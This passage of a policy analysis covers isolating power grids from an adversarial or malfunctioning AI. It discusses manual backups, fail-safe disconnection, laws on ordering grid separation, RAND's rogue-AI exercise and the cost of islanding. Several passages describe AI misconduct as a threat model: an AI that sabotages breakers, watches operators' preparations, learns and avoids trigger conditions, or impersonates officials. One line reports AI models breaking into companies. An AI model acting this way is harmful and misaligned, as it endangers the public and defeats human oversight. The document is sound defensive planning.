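The attackers also targeted two combined heat and power plants. At the larger, which supplies nearly half a million customers, security software blocked an attempt to erase data. The smaller heats the homes of about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reports that the plant's steam turbine and water treatment system stopped at about 7 a.m. The attackers had halted the controllers and locked them with a password. Staff reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

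Unplugging the smaller plant from the internet and the office would not have closed the route the attackers used. They came from a wind farm, over a private mobile network that the grid operator used to reach equipment at both places. The network's settings allowed any device on it to contact any other. CERT Polska found that such settings were common in Poland, and it now advises companies not to trust a private network they can't inspect any more than they trust the internet.

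The staff first thought a contractor had made a mistake. They began repairs at about 7:30, but the attackers stayed in the network until about 10:10. The repairs worked anyway, but an adversarial AI might have halted the controllers again. Resetting the controllers also erased their logs, which made the investigation harder. Disconnecting the mobile link first would have been safer, but nobody knew to suspect it.

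### Backups that need no software

Gruetzemacher argues that people don't have to outsmart a superintelligent system if their safeguards rely on physical limits that it can't get around. For a power grid, that is a reason to use old, simple equipment at the points where a cut has to work.

The most direct method is to operate breakers by hand, which requires trained crews, keys, printed diagrams and a way to reach the control room that doesn't use the suspect network. SANS and E-ISAC recommend that utilities rehearse cutting off remote access quickly and be able to shut down whole sections of the control network and run those parts manually. They also suggest limiting each workstation to one part of the grid, so that an AI that took over the workstation for the east could not use it to open breakers in the west.

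An electromechanical relay can also protect a line without software. Current from the line's measuring transformers flows through a coil and pulls a plunger or turns a disc. If the current is high enough for long enough, the moving part closes a contact, which trips the breaker. A technician changes the setting by adjusting the relay itself, so an AI with network access can't alter it. If a utility installs one of these relays beside each digital relay on its most important lines, those lines will still have basic protection when the digital relays fail as they did in Poland.

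These relays need regular adjustment, keep no record of what happened and can't report their own faults. A simple overcurrent relay also protects only against high current. It can't detect that a neighbour's control room has been compromised, so people still have to decide when to separate.

Some cuts will have to rely on network settings for years, because rewiring is expensive. A separate management network protects those settings, and the Australian Signals Directorate recommends connecting it through the dedicated management ports that some firewalls and routers have.

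### Disconnecting by default

Another approach is to make the connection end unless somebody renews it. A vendor's link could pass through a switch that an operator closes with a key and that springs open after four hours. If the vendor's engineer needs longer, the operator turns the key again. The link shuts off even if nobody has detected an AI, and an AI would have to persuade a person to extend it. CISA recommends that operators control remote access and limit its duration, though it doesn't specify this kind of switch.

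High-voltage breakers usually need power to trip, so they stay closed if their control supply fails. Engineers can fit a release that opens a breaker when it loses that supply, but then a battery fault would disconnect a healthy line. Whether to fit one depends on how much damage an unnecessary cut would do.

| Connection | Default if its control device fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's remote access | Disconnected | The utility can usually manage without it for days |
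| Office network to control network | Disconnected, once staff can work without it | Phone calls and paper can replace most of the data |
| Control room to substations | Connected | Operators lose sight of the grid when it fails |
| Tie line to a neighbouring grid | Connected | An unneeded separation can leave one side short of power |

Where the default is to stay connected, an adversarial AI could prevent the cut by disabling the device that makes it. The last two rows therefore need a manual backup more than the first two do.

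### Engineering for the worst outcome

Utilities cannot afford to duplicate every device, so they have to choose where non-digital backups matter most. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, developed a method for choosing, called consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering. It assumes that a skilled and determined attacker will get into the network. Industrial Cyber's *CIE and CCE methodologies can deliver engineered industrial systems* adds that attackers may already have been inside, unnoticed, for a long time. This assumption also fits an AI that a company installed itself, since the AI is already inside the network.

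The method has four phases. A team first ranks the worst effects sabotage could have on the organisation's critical functions. It then maps the systems and suppliers involved in each effect, works out how an attacker could cause it, and changes the engineering to prevent it.

For example, a team might decide that its worst outcome is the destruction of a large transformer that would take a year or more to replace. It would trace the cooling pumps, relays, maintenance contractors and software that keep the transformer safe, and might find that one compromised server could stop the pumps and hide the rising temperature. A better firewall would make this less likely, but a temperature switch wired straight to the breaker would prevent the damage even if an AI controlled the server, as long as the switch and the breaker worked. The laboratory's fact sheet, *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering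 Tier 1 Engagement Expectations* (2021), similarly distinguishes engineering solutions from purely cyber controls.

Starting from consequences is sensible when nobody can predict the AI's methods, because the temperature switch works against all of them. The first phase is the weak point, because the team won't protect against outcomes it hasn't identified, and a capable AI might identify more of them than the team does.

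The method also takes a lot of work, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *CCE Phase 1* (2023). The laboratory's most intensive projects are for organisations whose services are critical to national security. A small utility is more likely to use the laboratory's general guides, such as the *CIE Analysis Process for Engineered Systems*, which covers retrofits as well as new designs.

### The American law on non-digital controls

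US senators introduced a bill on the subject in June 2016, six months after the attack in Ukraine, and Congress passed a version of it in December 2019 as part of a defence law. The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Securing Energy Infrastructure Act* (2019) says that the Ukrainian attack could well have been worse and that Ukraine relied on manual technology more than most American utilities did.

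The law required the Energy Department to set up a two-year pilot programme at the national laboratories with volunteer energy companies. According to CustomsMobile's copy of the text, the programme was to evaluate ways of isolating the most critical control systems, including "analog and nondigital control systems", purpose-built systems and physical controls. Congress authorised $10 million for the pilot and another $1.5 million for a working group, which was to develop a national engineering strategy, and for the Energy Secretary's reports to Congress on the results.

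The department later published the strategy, and Control Global's *Cyber-informed engineering protects proactively* reports that the strategy now guides Idaho's research and that the laboratory is taking the ideas to engineering schools. The law encouraged research into non-digital backups but did not require utilities to install them. It also gave no agency power to issue new regulations, and it shields companies from liability for not taking part.

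### What manual backup costs

Travel time limits what crews can do. Suppose Southern has 40 substations and ten crews, and each visit takes an hour including the drive. Reaching all 40 would take four hours. If only four substations have tie lines, four crews could separate Southern from its neighbours in about an hour. That is useful when operators have a warning, or when they want to keep a line disconnected after relays have opened it, but it is too slow to stop a cascade, which can split a grid within 20 seconds.

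Southern could staff the four substations around the clock, but this is expensive. Covering one post for all 168 hours of a week takes at least four people working 40 hours each, or about five with holidays and training. With two people on duty at each site for safety, the four substations would need 40 staff. A cheaper plan is to send crews out only when the risk is high, much as Stockton describes grid managers adding emergency staff before a hurricane, but this would fail if the AI gave no warning.

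Utilities often lend each other crews after storms, but they may have none to spare in a sector-level AI failure. Each utility should therefore plan on only the crews it employs or has under firm contract.

Manual operating skills are harder to keep than staff. An operator who has always had a working screen may never have run a shift from paper diagrams and phone calls, and the older colleagues who did may have retired. Mistakes in manual switching can black out a town or kill a worker. Practice makes them less likely but carries some risk itself, because a realistic exercise involves real breakers. A utility can lower that risk by practising at one substation at a time, on days with low demand. It would still have to test several together occasionally to find out whether the control room can keep track of them by phone.

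Backup devices also cause false trips. If either of two relays can open a line, the line is better protected against a relay that fails to act, but a fault in either can disconnect it needlessly. Engineers sometimes install three devices and require two to agree. If each has a 1% chance of giving a false signal in a given month, the chance that at least two do so in the same month is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

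or about 0.03%, compared with 1% for a single device. The calculation assumes that the devices fail independently. Three relays with the same software don't offer that against an AI, which could alter all of them in the same way. A mixture of digital and electromechanical relays would come closer.

These costs are a good reason to concentrate manual backups at a few points, such as the tie-line breakers, the cables at the edge of the control network and the equipment that would take longest to repair. A utility that only needs to separate itself has far fewer places to reach than Ukraine's crews, who had to visit dozens of substations because the intruders had already opened the breakers.

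### A checklist for an independent cut

A utility can ask the following questions about each cut in its isolation plan. If the answers to the first four are poor, the cut may still stop an accidental failure, but an adversarial AI could probably defeat it.

1. Can a person make the cut without logging in to anything? A hand-operated breaker release passes this test, and a firewall rule fails it.
2. If the cut needs electricity, could anyone turn off that supply over a network?
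3. Could anyone reverse the cut remotely? A padlocked disconnect switch and a cable in a locked room are both safe from this.
4. Can staff confirm the cut without using the control system, by looking at it or by testing with a separate instrument?
5. Do operators have at least one source of information, such as a directly wired meter, that would tell them to make the cut even if their screens looked normal?
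6. Which side of the cut is the AI on? Unplugging the office does nothing about an AI in the SCADA server.
7. Have staff looked for other routes, including mobile modems, private networks and backup cables?
8. If the device that makes the cut breaks, does it leave the link in the state the utility wants?
9. How long does the cut take, including travel, and how much damage could the AI do in that time?
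10. Have the people on the current shift practised it with the control system switched off?

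## Who may order a disconnection and how fast

Even when a crew can open a tie line by hand, someone with authority must send the crew. Grid operators can order many disconnections on their own. Governments can order larger ones, but legislators wrote most of the laws granting that power for storms, shortages and human attackers.

### What operators may do without asking

North American operators have a duty to act, not just permission. NERC's mandatory standard *Transmission Operations* requires each transmission operator to keep its area reliable by acting itself or by instructing others. Power stations, distribution companies and balancing authorities must follow those instructions unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. Régie de l'énergie's *Reliability Coordination* (2017), the Quebec regulator's copy of a related standard, gives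 the same duty to the coordinators who oversee reliability across a wider region.

An operator at Southern who sees violent power swings on the tie line to Northern could therefore open it without asking anyone. An operator who only suspects that an AI is in Northern's control room has a weaker justification, because the grid is still reliable at that moment and opening the line might make it less so.

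The standard lets operators approve planned outages of their monitoring equipment and communication channels, as long as they tell the regional coordinator and affected neighbours. But it also requires them to maintain redundant links for exchanging live data, and to use whatever readings they need from outside their own area. A utility in the last stage of the Australian isolation plan would have cut those links. It could argue that its duty to keep the grid reliable comes first, but the standard makes no exception for deliberate isolation.

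European rules are more specific about tie lines. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196* (2017), the EU's code for grid emergencies, allows a transmission operator to disconnect a cross-border line if it coordinates with its neighbours and doesn't push the rest of the system into an emergency or a blackout. It may skip the coordination only in exceptional circumstances involving a breach of operating limits, to protect staff or equipment. It then has 30 days to send its regulator and neighbours a report explaining what it did and why. The UK kept a version of the code in domestic law after leaving the EU.

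The code applies the same test for disconnecting a line whether the cause is an AI malfunction or a fallen tree. Disconnecting early is difficult, however. Suppose Northern and Southern are in different EU countries, and the AI in Northern's control room hasn't interfered with the grid yet. Because voltage and frequency are normal, Southern has to coordinate with its neighbours, including Northern, before it disconnects. A phone call might be enough, but the AI could be listening if Northern's phones run over its office network. The code also obliges operators to help a neighbour in an emergency if they safely can. An AI that could imitate Northern's dispatchers might use that duty to keep the line connected.

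European operators can also disconnect large users they have listed in their defence plans, and those users must stay off until they receive new instructions. That would be useful against a data centre swinging its demand on purpose, provided the operator had listed it.

### The American power to order a separation

In 2015 Congress gave the federal government a much broader power under section 215A of the Federal Power Act. Once the president declares a grid security emergency in writing, the energy secretary may order, without notice or a hearing, any measures they judge necessary to protect or restore critical electric infrastructure. That infrastructure includes virtual systems as well as physical ones, so the secretary could probably order utilities to isolate their control networks. Stockton considers an order to split the grid into islands well within this power.

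The orders can bind NERC, its regional bodies and any owner, user or operator of critical electric infrastructure. A data centre that takes its power directly from the transmission grid might count as a user. A company that only sells software to utilities probably doesn't, so the secretary would have to order every utility to cut its link to the vendor, which is much slower than ordering the vendor to stop its service. The orders also don't cover most local distribution networks. According to an earlier report from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, this is a problem because those networks often carry electricity over the last mile to military bases and other critical customers.

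The Code of Federal Regulations' *Internal Procedures for Issuance of a Grid Security Emergency Order* (2018) describes how the Energy Department would issue such an order. An emergency council meets at least once, sets up task groups and makes recommendations to the secretary. If there is time, officials consult industry, other agencies, Canada and Mexico. The secretary can replace all these steps with a faster procedure.

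A utility that finds an order unclear or technically unworkable can ask the secretary in writing to reconsider, and the secretary may suspend the order in the meantime. The department's rules provide for posting these requests on its website, subject to its disclosure rules. Posting them during an AI emergency would be unwise, because an adversarial AI could learn from them which utilities were struggling to comply.

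Each order expires after 15 days, and the president must make a new written finding for every renewal. Ukraine's grid ran alone for 21 days, so a separation of that length in the United States would need one renewal.

The department confirmed in its Federal Register (2018) notice that utilities may take urgent action after a declaration without waiting for an order.

### Whether an AI can commit a "malicious act"

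The statute limits the causes of a grid security emergency to a geomagnetic storm, a direct physical attack, and "a malicious act using electronic communication or an electromagnetic pulse". An AI failure would have to qualify as a malicious act.

An accidental failure almost certainly doesn't count as a "malicious act." If forty utilities' forecasting agents reacted to one another and began tripping equipment, nobody would have intended any harm. Congress separately named one cause that has no attacker, the geomagnetic storm, which suggests it didn't mean "malicious act" to cover accidents.

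An adversarial AI is a harder case. The statute doesn't define "malicious" or require the actor to be human. A government lawyer could argue that an AI which hides its activity and sabotages breakers is acting maliciously in any ordinary sense. But malice normally refers to a person's state of mind, and a court might be reluctant to find it in software. An AI might also black out a city while pursuing another aim, such as keeping its own data centre running. That is closer to recklessness, the word Anthropic used for its models' behaviour when they broke into real companies. If a person directed the AI or deliberately released it, that person's malice would probably be enough.

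The wording poses a second difficulty because the act must disrupt electronic devices or networks essential to the grid, with significant adverse effects on reliability. An AI with an operator's login could open breakers through a SCADA system that was working correctly. That might count as disrupting the breakers, but the phrase fits malware that disables equipment much better than it fits valid commands from the wrong source.

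In the first hours these doubts might not matter. The president would probably have some reason to suspect a human attacker, and an imminent danger is enough for a declaration. The Johns Hopkins report notes that the law doesn't define "imminent", which leaves the president wide discretion. Utilities can seek a rehearing and judicial review, but a court probably wouldn't rule before the first order expired.

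The doubts would return at the first renewal. If investigators had found by then that nobody caused the failure deliberately, the event might no longer fit the definition. The president could still renew the order by finding that the measure "continues to be required", which doesn't depend on malice. It would be simpler for Congress to list loss of control over an AI system in the definition, alongside geomagnetic storms, so that nobody had to establish a motive.

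### Why the older power fits poorly

Section 202(c) of the same act, also in the U.S. Code, has the opposite problem. It applies in wartime and in emergencies caused by a jump in demand, a shortage of electricity, fuel or equipment, or "other causes", which could easily include an AI malfunction. But it lets the government order temporary connections and the generation, delivery, interchange or transmission of electricity, whereas opening a tie line is a disconnection. The department's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (1981) likewise describe ordering utilities to connect facilities or to generate or deliver power.

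The secretary might use the power over interchange to set the scheduled flow on a tie line to zero, but the line would stay closed, so swings in frequency and voltage would still cross it. Section 202(c) would be more useful after a separation, for ordering power stations inside an island to keep running.

### Australia's intervention powers

An Australian minister can authorise government intervention in a cyber incident as well as orders to the affected company. According to an outline by the Australian Department of Home Affairs, the department's secretary asks the minister to authorise a specific action. The minister must be satisfied that a cyber incident is affecting a critical infrastructure asset, that it creates a material risk of serious prejudice to the national interest, and that no other regulatory regime could resolve it. The secretary can then direct the company to hand over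 information, direct it to take a specific action, or ask a government agency to deal with the incident.

That last power would matter if a company refused to disconnect or had lost control of its own systems. The outline's tests concern the incident's effects, so they suit an AI failure better than the American wording does, although much would depend on whether a malfunction counted as an incident. The Australian Government's *Security of Critical Infrastructure and Other Legislation Amendment (Enhanced Response and Prevention)* (2024) also treats some systems that store business data as part of the infrastructure asset, which might include an office server running an AI.

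The weakness of these powers is that they are slow to use. Lander & Rogers, an Australian law firm, notes that using them lawfully requires a complex technical and legal assessment in a high-risk situation, and that the minister must also follow prescribed steps. The secretary has to consult the company and consider whether a direction is proportionate and technically feasible. These safeguards are sensible, but a company that can isolate itself will nearly always be faster.

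### Four exercises about who was responsible

RAND simulated how American officials might make such decisions in its Robot Insurgency exercises, where groups of 11 to 14 people spent two hours playing the president's senior national security advisers. It ran the scenario four times over two months starting in spring 2025, with a total of 50 participants. About a third were current or former government officials, and most of the rest were researchers.

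In the first turn, a cyberattack struck vehicles, drones, robots, and power and water systems across the United States, and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The players didn't know who had done it, and what they wanted to do depended on whom they suspected. If they suspected China, they saw an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If they suspected terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they suspected a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while cooperating closely with it.

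The second turn was set about a week later. The players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, spread through computers worldwide and were taking over factories. Many thought it might by then be nearly impossible to respond effectively.

The players also looked for steps that would be right whoever was responsible. They settled on strengthening cyber defences around critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. When they considered unplugging infrastructure, they didn't know which systems were most at risk, so they relied on the government's general list of critical sectors. They doubted that the country could carry out a wide shutdown. Some wanted physical shutdown switches built into equipment, which raised concerns about security and civil rights.

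Four short discussions of a scenario that RAND wrote to emphasise loss of control are weak evidence of what a real government would do, but they do show a flaw in the American law. Isolating a control network is a sensible response to a Chinese attack, a terrorist attack or a rogue AI, so officials shouldn't need to know which one they face. Under Section 215A, however, the legal basis for the order depends on the answer. In RAND's scenario, the president could have declared an emergency in the first turn, when the attack looked malicious. The case for declaring one would have been weaker in the second turn, after investigators had traced the attack to AI agents with no known motive.

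### Decision times and physical times

The grid can fail long before investigators finish their work. The table shows how fast events happen and who could realistically make a decision in that time. The entries for governments are estimates because section 215A sets no deadline for issuing an order.

| Timescale | On the grid or network | Who can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds | The last stage of a cascade splits a grid in 5 to 20 seconds | Nobody, so relays act on settings that engineers chose earlier |
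| Half an hour | A second Swiss line failed 24 minutes after the first in 2003 | Control-room operators, who must assess the grid's condition at least every 30 minutes |
| An hour | Four crews open a small utility's tie lines by hand | The utility's managers and the regional coordinator |
| Several hours | GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run through a test network took 5 hours 18 minutes | The president and energy secretary, if they skip most of the consultation |
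| A week | AI agents spread worldwide in RAND's scenario | Officials who want to know who was responsible before they act |
| Several weeks | Ukraine's grid ran alone for 21 days | The president, who must renew an American order every 15 days |

A government order is therefore far too slow to stop a cascade that has started. It can help only if the government acts on a warning, before the cascade begins.

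### Separating on grid conditions or on warning

Stockton compares two ways of deciding when to split the American grid. In separation on condition, relays or operators open the tie lines when measurements show a cascade is about to begin. In separation on warning, the president orders the split because intelligence suggests an attack is imminent or under way.

Waiting for grid conditions to trigger separation gives operators the most time to save the grid by ordinary means, and makes a needless separation less likely. But it relies on sensors and relays that an attacker could tamper with. Neighbouring islands would also have to separate at almost the same instant, or one island's departure would disturb the rest. Separating on a warning instead lets staff agree on a time by phone and adjust generation first, but the country would sometimes break up a grid that its operators could have held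 together. Stockton accepts that drawback and would keep condition-triggered separation as a fallback.

To reduce the risk of splitting the grid over a false alarm, Stockton suggests issuing orders in phases as the threat grows:

1. Utilities bring extra generators online, including coal units that need more than 12 hours to start, and return lines and power stations from maintenance. The government suspends wholesale electricity markets and fixes a price.
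2. Operators prepare to work without SCADA, confirm which tie lines they will open, and check their plans for shedding load.
3. Regions short of power gradually shed load and reduce imports, and then operators open the tie lines.

The early steps cost money but don't cut anyone off, so a president could order them on fairly weak evidence. They would also shorten the time needed for the last step. But an adversarial AI inside a utility's systems could watch the preparations and act before the tie lines opened, so utilities would need to relay instructions for the second phase by phone or on paper.

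The larger difficulty is getting a warning. Stockton expects an attack on the grid to come during an international crisis, when intelligence agencies would already be watching for it. An AI failure might happen when there is no crisis. The AI's developer or a single utility could be the first to know, and neither may notice quickly. Anthropic took about six months to discover the first of its models' break-ins. It would make sense to add a trigger for AI failures based on the control systems themselves. If two utilities using the same vendor's software both confirmed breaker operations that nobody had ordered, other utilities could begin preparing to separate while the grid was still stable.

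### Hesitation, false alarms and misuse

A president might well hesitate to order separation because it would leave some regions short of power. Stockton worries that no order would come until attacks were already causing massive disruption. Utility executives would also be reluctant to act first, since none would want to explain a national emergency to the public before the president did.

An adversary could also try to provoke a separation by faking preparations for an attack. Stockton thinks the risk of American retaliation would discourage this, which is plausible for a government but not very reassuring if the adversary is an AI. The Johns Hopkins report suggests that an adversary might provoke a separation to crash utilities' share prices or cause panic. It also warns against publishing exact thresholds for a declaration, because an attacker could stay just below them.

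Forged orders are a more immediate worry. Stockton warns that attackers might block the channels the Energy Department uses or imitate its officials with deepfakes. An operator who received a convincing video call from the energy secretary would have to choose between possibly obeying a forgery and possibly disobeying a genuine order, for which the department can penalise utilities. Printed codes exchanged in advance or a return call on a separate line would settle most such cases in a minute.

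A genuine order could also be foolish. A former regulator told Stockton, "We could have an X post and the entire grid would segment". Stockton replies that a real decision would follow a more structured process with advice from the intelligence agencies, but that is a prediction about how presidents behave. The statute requires a written finding, an order from an energy secretary whom the president can dismiss, and prompt notice to congressional committees with a justification, but it doesn't require Congress to approve. The 15-day limit is a firmer check, though a needless separation could do most of its damage on the first day.

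### Who pays for a wrong decision

If Southern opens its tie lines to contain a suspected AI takeover that turns out to be a software bug, and Northern blacks out as a result, Northern's customers will want to know who pays for the damage.

Southern has some protection if it acted under a section 215A order. Anything it had to do to comply doesn't count as a violation of the Federal Power Act or of reliability standards, so it wouldn't be in violation of the rules on exchanging data. The protection in section 202(c) for breaches of environmental law also applies. A utility loses the legal protection if it is grossly negligent. FERC has to set up a way for Southern to recover any substantial costs that it prudently incurred and can't recover through its prices. Where an order protects supply to a designated defence facility, that facility pays the extra cost.

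None of this plainly covers an ordinary damages claim, such as one from a factory in Northern whose furnaces cooled and cracked. The exception for gross negligence refers to lawsuits in general, so Southern might argue that Congress intended a wider shield, but the statute doesn't explicitly provide one.

If Southern acted before there was an order, it doesn't have even this much protection. The effect on its decision could be large. A cut is worth making when

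p × L > C

where p is the probability that the failure is real and will spread, L is the loss the cut would prevent, and C is the cost of cutting. Suppose separation costs $50 million and would prevent a loss of $2 billion. Southern should then act once p passes 50 / 2,000, or 2.5%. But most of the $2 billion would fall on customers and other companies. If Southern would bear only $100 million of it, and could be sued for the whole $50 million, its own threshold is 50 / 100, or 50%. A company that considers only its own losses would wait until the failure was as likely as not.

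### The case for authorising cuts in advance

Governments could lower that threshold by deciding beforehand which cuts utilities may make and protecting utilities that make them in good faith. The Johns Hopkins report recommends a related measure, template orders that the Energy Department and utilities draft together before an emergency. Each would be specific enough for a utility to plan and practise, but flexible enough to suit different grids. Utilities could also point out before an attack if an order was technically impossible. According to Stockton, the department and the industry have so far discussed only orders for restoring power, not ones for protecting the grid before an attack.

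Advance authorisation also helps if communications fail, because operators who already have permission don't need to receive an order or judge whether it is genuine.

There are good arguments against giving shift supervisors legal protection to disconnect under preset conditions. An AI that learned the conditions could avoid triggering them, or trigger them deliberately to make utilities disconnect from one another. The conditions may also be wrong a year after engineers write them, because the grid has changed. Legal protection might make utilities careless, since the people who lose power in a separation are often another company's customers. Some of these decisions also determine which hospitals and neighbourhoods lose electricity, which is a heavy responsibility for a shift supervisor.

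These objections are strong for tie lines but weak for most data links. If a supervisor cuts a vendor's remote access on a false suspicion, the utility is inconvenienced for a few days but no customers lose power. Regulators could safely give every control room standing permission to do that, and to disconnect the office network once staff can work without it. For tie lines, neighbouring utilities and their regional coordinator could agree on written conditions for cutting them, such as unexplained breaker operations that staff have confirmed on a directly wired meter. Splitting a whole region should still need a government order, much as Gruetzemacher would have officials authorise stronger measures one step at a time. The government could also issue a standing order for when operators can't reach it, and let that order lapse each year unless the utilities have rehearsed it.

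## Running in isolation and what it costs

Anyone who authorises isolation in advance needs a rough idea of the expense and disruption involved. Somebody has to pay every year for spare generation, duplicate servers and crews who practise, even if the isolation plan is never used. Each day of isolation then adds losses, mainly from lost service and slower work. Unnecessary isolation causes the same daily losses without preventing any harm.

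### What an island gives up

A region that opens its tie lines loses its imports at once. Stockton cites US government figures showing that states trade almost 10% of the country's electricity among themselves. ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, reports that EU customers lost power for less than two hours on average in 2024, and that none of those outages came from a shortage of supply. Sharing power across borders is part of the reason, though EU countries also spent almost €11 billion that year on nearly 40 schemes to secure supply.

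The region in the earlier example has 8,000 megawatts of generation and 10,000 of demand, so separation leaves it 2,000 megawatts short. The real gap may be larger because the region also loses its neighbours' reserves. If its largest power station produces 500 megawatts, the region should hold back that much in case the station fails, which leaves only 7,500 for customers. It could supply all 8,000 megawatts and keep no reserve, but relays would then cut off more customers whenever a large unit failed.

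### Choosing who loses power

Operators usually share out a shortage through rotating outages. They cut off one group of neighbourhoods for an hour or two, then another, and try to spare hospitals, waterworks and major military bases. The time each remaining customer spends without power depends on how much demand the operators protect:

hours off per day = 24 × shortfall / (total demand − protected demand)

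If the region is 2,000 megawatts short and protects 4,000 megawatts of demand, the customers who make up the other 6,000 lose power for 24 × 2,000 / 6,000, or 8 hours a day. That is more than the average EU customer loses in four years. If the protected demand grows to 6,000 megawatts, the others lose power for 12 hours a day. The protected demand also tends to be larger than the critical customers' own demand, because the circuit that feeds a hospital often feeds the streets around it.

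California would struggle as an island because it imports more electricity than any state except Virginia, even though it generates more than all but three other states. Some of the imported power comes from plants in Arizona and Utah that Californian utilities partly own, and some from dams in the Pacific Northwest. Stockton's proposed Californian island includes none of them. If the state had been an island during the September 2022 heat wave, losing its roughly 8,000 megawatts of imports for five hours one evening would have left its customers short by 40,000 megawatt-hours. Stockton considers extending the island to include the outside plants, but this would disrupt the plans for neighbouring islands, and a cascade could start more easily in a larger island.

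If the island that included Washington, DC, ran short of power, operators might have to cut off homes in Pennsylvania to keep federal buildings supplied. Even protecting the capital's water would mean protecting a wide area, because DC Water serves 725 square miles, including parts of neighbouring counties. Stockton also doubts that grid managers have mapped everything the military needs to move troops from bases to ports, so they could cut off an essential site without knowing.

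Data centres are an obvious place to start shedding load. They used about 4.4% of US electricity in 2025, and Stockton cites projections of 6.7% to 12% by 2028. At 4.4%, data centres in the example region would use 440 megawatts, about a fifth of the shortfall. Cutting them off might also stop copies of the AI. But some data centres hold hospital records or process payments, so operators would need to know beforehand which ones they could disconnect.

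Stockton considers it nearly certain that separation would cause economic losses and deaths inside the islands, and wants grid operators protected from liability. An eight-hour outage is an inconvenience in mild weather but can kill people during a heat wave or a hard frost.

### Putting a price on lost electricity

Economists measure the damage from a shortage with the value of lost load, the cost to customers of each megawatt-hour they don't receive. If the region sheds 2,000 megawatts for 24 hours, customers go without 48,000 megawatt-hours, which at €10,000 each costs them €480 million.

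The €10,000 is a round number near the low end of the published range. ACER's *Variation in the VOLL in Member States* puts the value of lost load at €7,000 in Greece and €69,000 in the Netherlands. That gap is too large to reflect only a difference in how much the two countries need electricity. ACER's *Evaluation of responses* (2026) attributes some of the variation to countries applying the common method inconsistently.

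Estimates also vary widely with the question researchers ask. ACER's *VOLL depending on the approach to assessing it* gives three values for Belgium: €11,480 from macroeconomic data, €12,827 from asking customers what they would pay to avoid an outage, and €55,024 from asking what compensation they would want for accepting one. People generally demand more to give up something they have than they would pay to obtain it.

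| Value of lost load | Euros per MWh | Cost of shedding 2,000 MW for a day |
|---|---|---|
| Greece | 7,000 | €336 million |
| Round figure | 10,000 | €480 million |
| Belgium, from macroeconomic data | 11,480 | €551 million |
| Belgium, what customers would pay | 12,827 | €616 million |
| Belgium, compensation customers would want | 55,024 | €2.6 billion |
| Netherlands | 69,000 | €3.3 billion |

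It seems better to treat the compensation figure as an upper limit, because survey respondents have no reason to keep their demands modest. There is still a case for using it, since a deliberate separation takes away a supply that customers already have.

These values may also not suit a long outage. The regulators of Ireland's all-island electricity market settled on €16,464 per megawatt-hour, but they had surveyed people about a one-hour cut on a winter evening without notice, according to the SEM Committee's *Calculation of a single Value of Lost Load within the SEM*. Planned rotating cuts might do less damage per megawatt-hour, because a factory with a day's warning can shut down its furnaces safely. After a week without power, the damage per megawatt-hour could be higher, as food spoils and small businesses run out of cash.

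*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) applies the same method to a scenario in which AI systems cause longer and more frequent blackouts. Using $10,000 per megawatt-hour as a lower bound, it estimates a cost of $0.82 billion. That corresponds to 82,000 megawatt-hours, or about 41 hours of the example region's shortage.

### Paying for readiness

A region that expects to be short of power can build generation in advance. For a whole grid, this can cost as much as the €1.6 billion Baltic project. Single sites usually use a microgrid. Stockton cites average costs of $2.1 million per megawatt for community microgrids and $4 million for commercial and industrial ones. Stockton says that microgrids also need batteries, control software and new distribution equipment, and that engineers design most of them from scratch for each customer.

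The cost of a microgrid can be discouraging. One proposed for two to three square miles of downtown Cleveland, Ohio, would have cost about $100 million and was never built. The US military, however, paid $400 million for one at Yokota Air Base in Japan.

Covering the example region's whole 2,000-megawatt shortage with microgrids would cost $4.2 billion to $8 billion. If a euro is worth roughly a dollar, that equals the damage from 9 to 17 days of shortage at €10,000 per megawatt-hour. Few regions expect to spend that long in isolation, so the expense would be hard to justify by the avoided damage alone. Covering only 200 megawatts for hospitals, waterworks and a military base would cost $420 million to $800 million. An average price per megawatt-hour is most likely to understate the losses of these customers.

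Readiness also includes securing equipment that has to stay connected. According to Batteries International, the security company Centrii estimates that bringing the batteries on the Texas grid up to level 2 of the IEC 62443 security standard would cost $800 million to $2.8 billion, while a coordinated attack on them would cause $12 billion to $65 billion in damage. Centrii counts about 1,500 units as 5.4% of the fleet, so the upgrade would cost roughly $29,000 to $100,000 per unit. The company works in this market, so its damage figures deserve some caution. Level 2 is too low a target for defending against a capable AI.

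### Working with the network cut off

Cutting data links is usually much less disruptive than opening tie lines, because customers keep their power. It does create extra work for staff, which grows the longer the isolation lasts. On the first day, they phone in readings that used to arrive automatically. Within weeks, they also have a backlog of records to enter, equipment waiting for security updates, and memory sticks to scan before use.

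The Australian Signals Directorate lists reduced external visibility of the utility's equipment among the risks, which affects security as well as scheduling. Many organisations pay another company to watch their networks for intruders. That company can't watch the control network once it is isolated, even though an AI may still be inside. The utility needs its own monitoring on the isolated side, with staff who can interpret it, or a data diode that carries the logs out.

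The Directorate also advises operators to check that their contracts include priority support. Priority helps less in a sector-level failure, when forty utilities may have the same guarantee from one vendor. A utility can avoid waiting for the vendor only for repairs that its own staff can do with spare parts it already has.

### Three organisations that lost or cut their networks

The aluminium company Norsk Hydro had to work this way after a cyberattack on 19 March 2019. Meyer reports in *Aluminum Giant Norsk Hydro Targeted by ‘Extensive Cyber-Attack’* (2019) that the company switched to manual operation "as far as possible" on the first day. Nine days later, four of its five business areas were producing at normal speed with manual workarounds, according to Norsk Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 28* (2019).

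The fifth area, Extruded Solutions, shapes aluminium into products for other manufacturers. Norsk Hydro estimated that it lost 300 to 350 million kroner in the first full week, most of it in this area. The total loss was about 800 million kroner, according to Norsk Hydro's *Cyber-attack on Hydro*, with roughly 40% of it in that week. The company's energy business kept running normally, which is encouraging for utilities. The attack also damaged office computers across the company, so the total includes far more than the cost of manual work.

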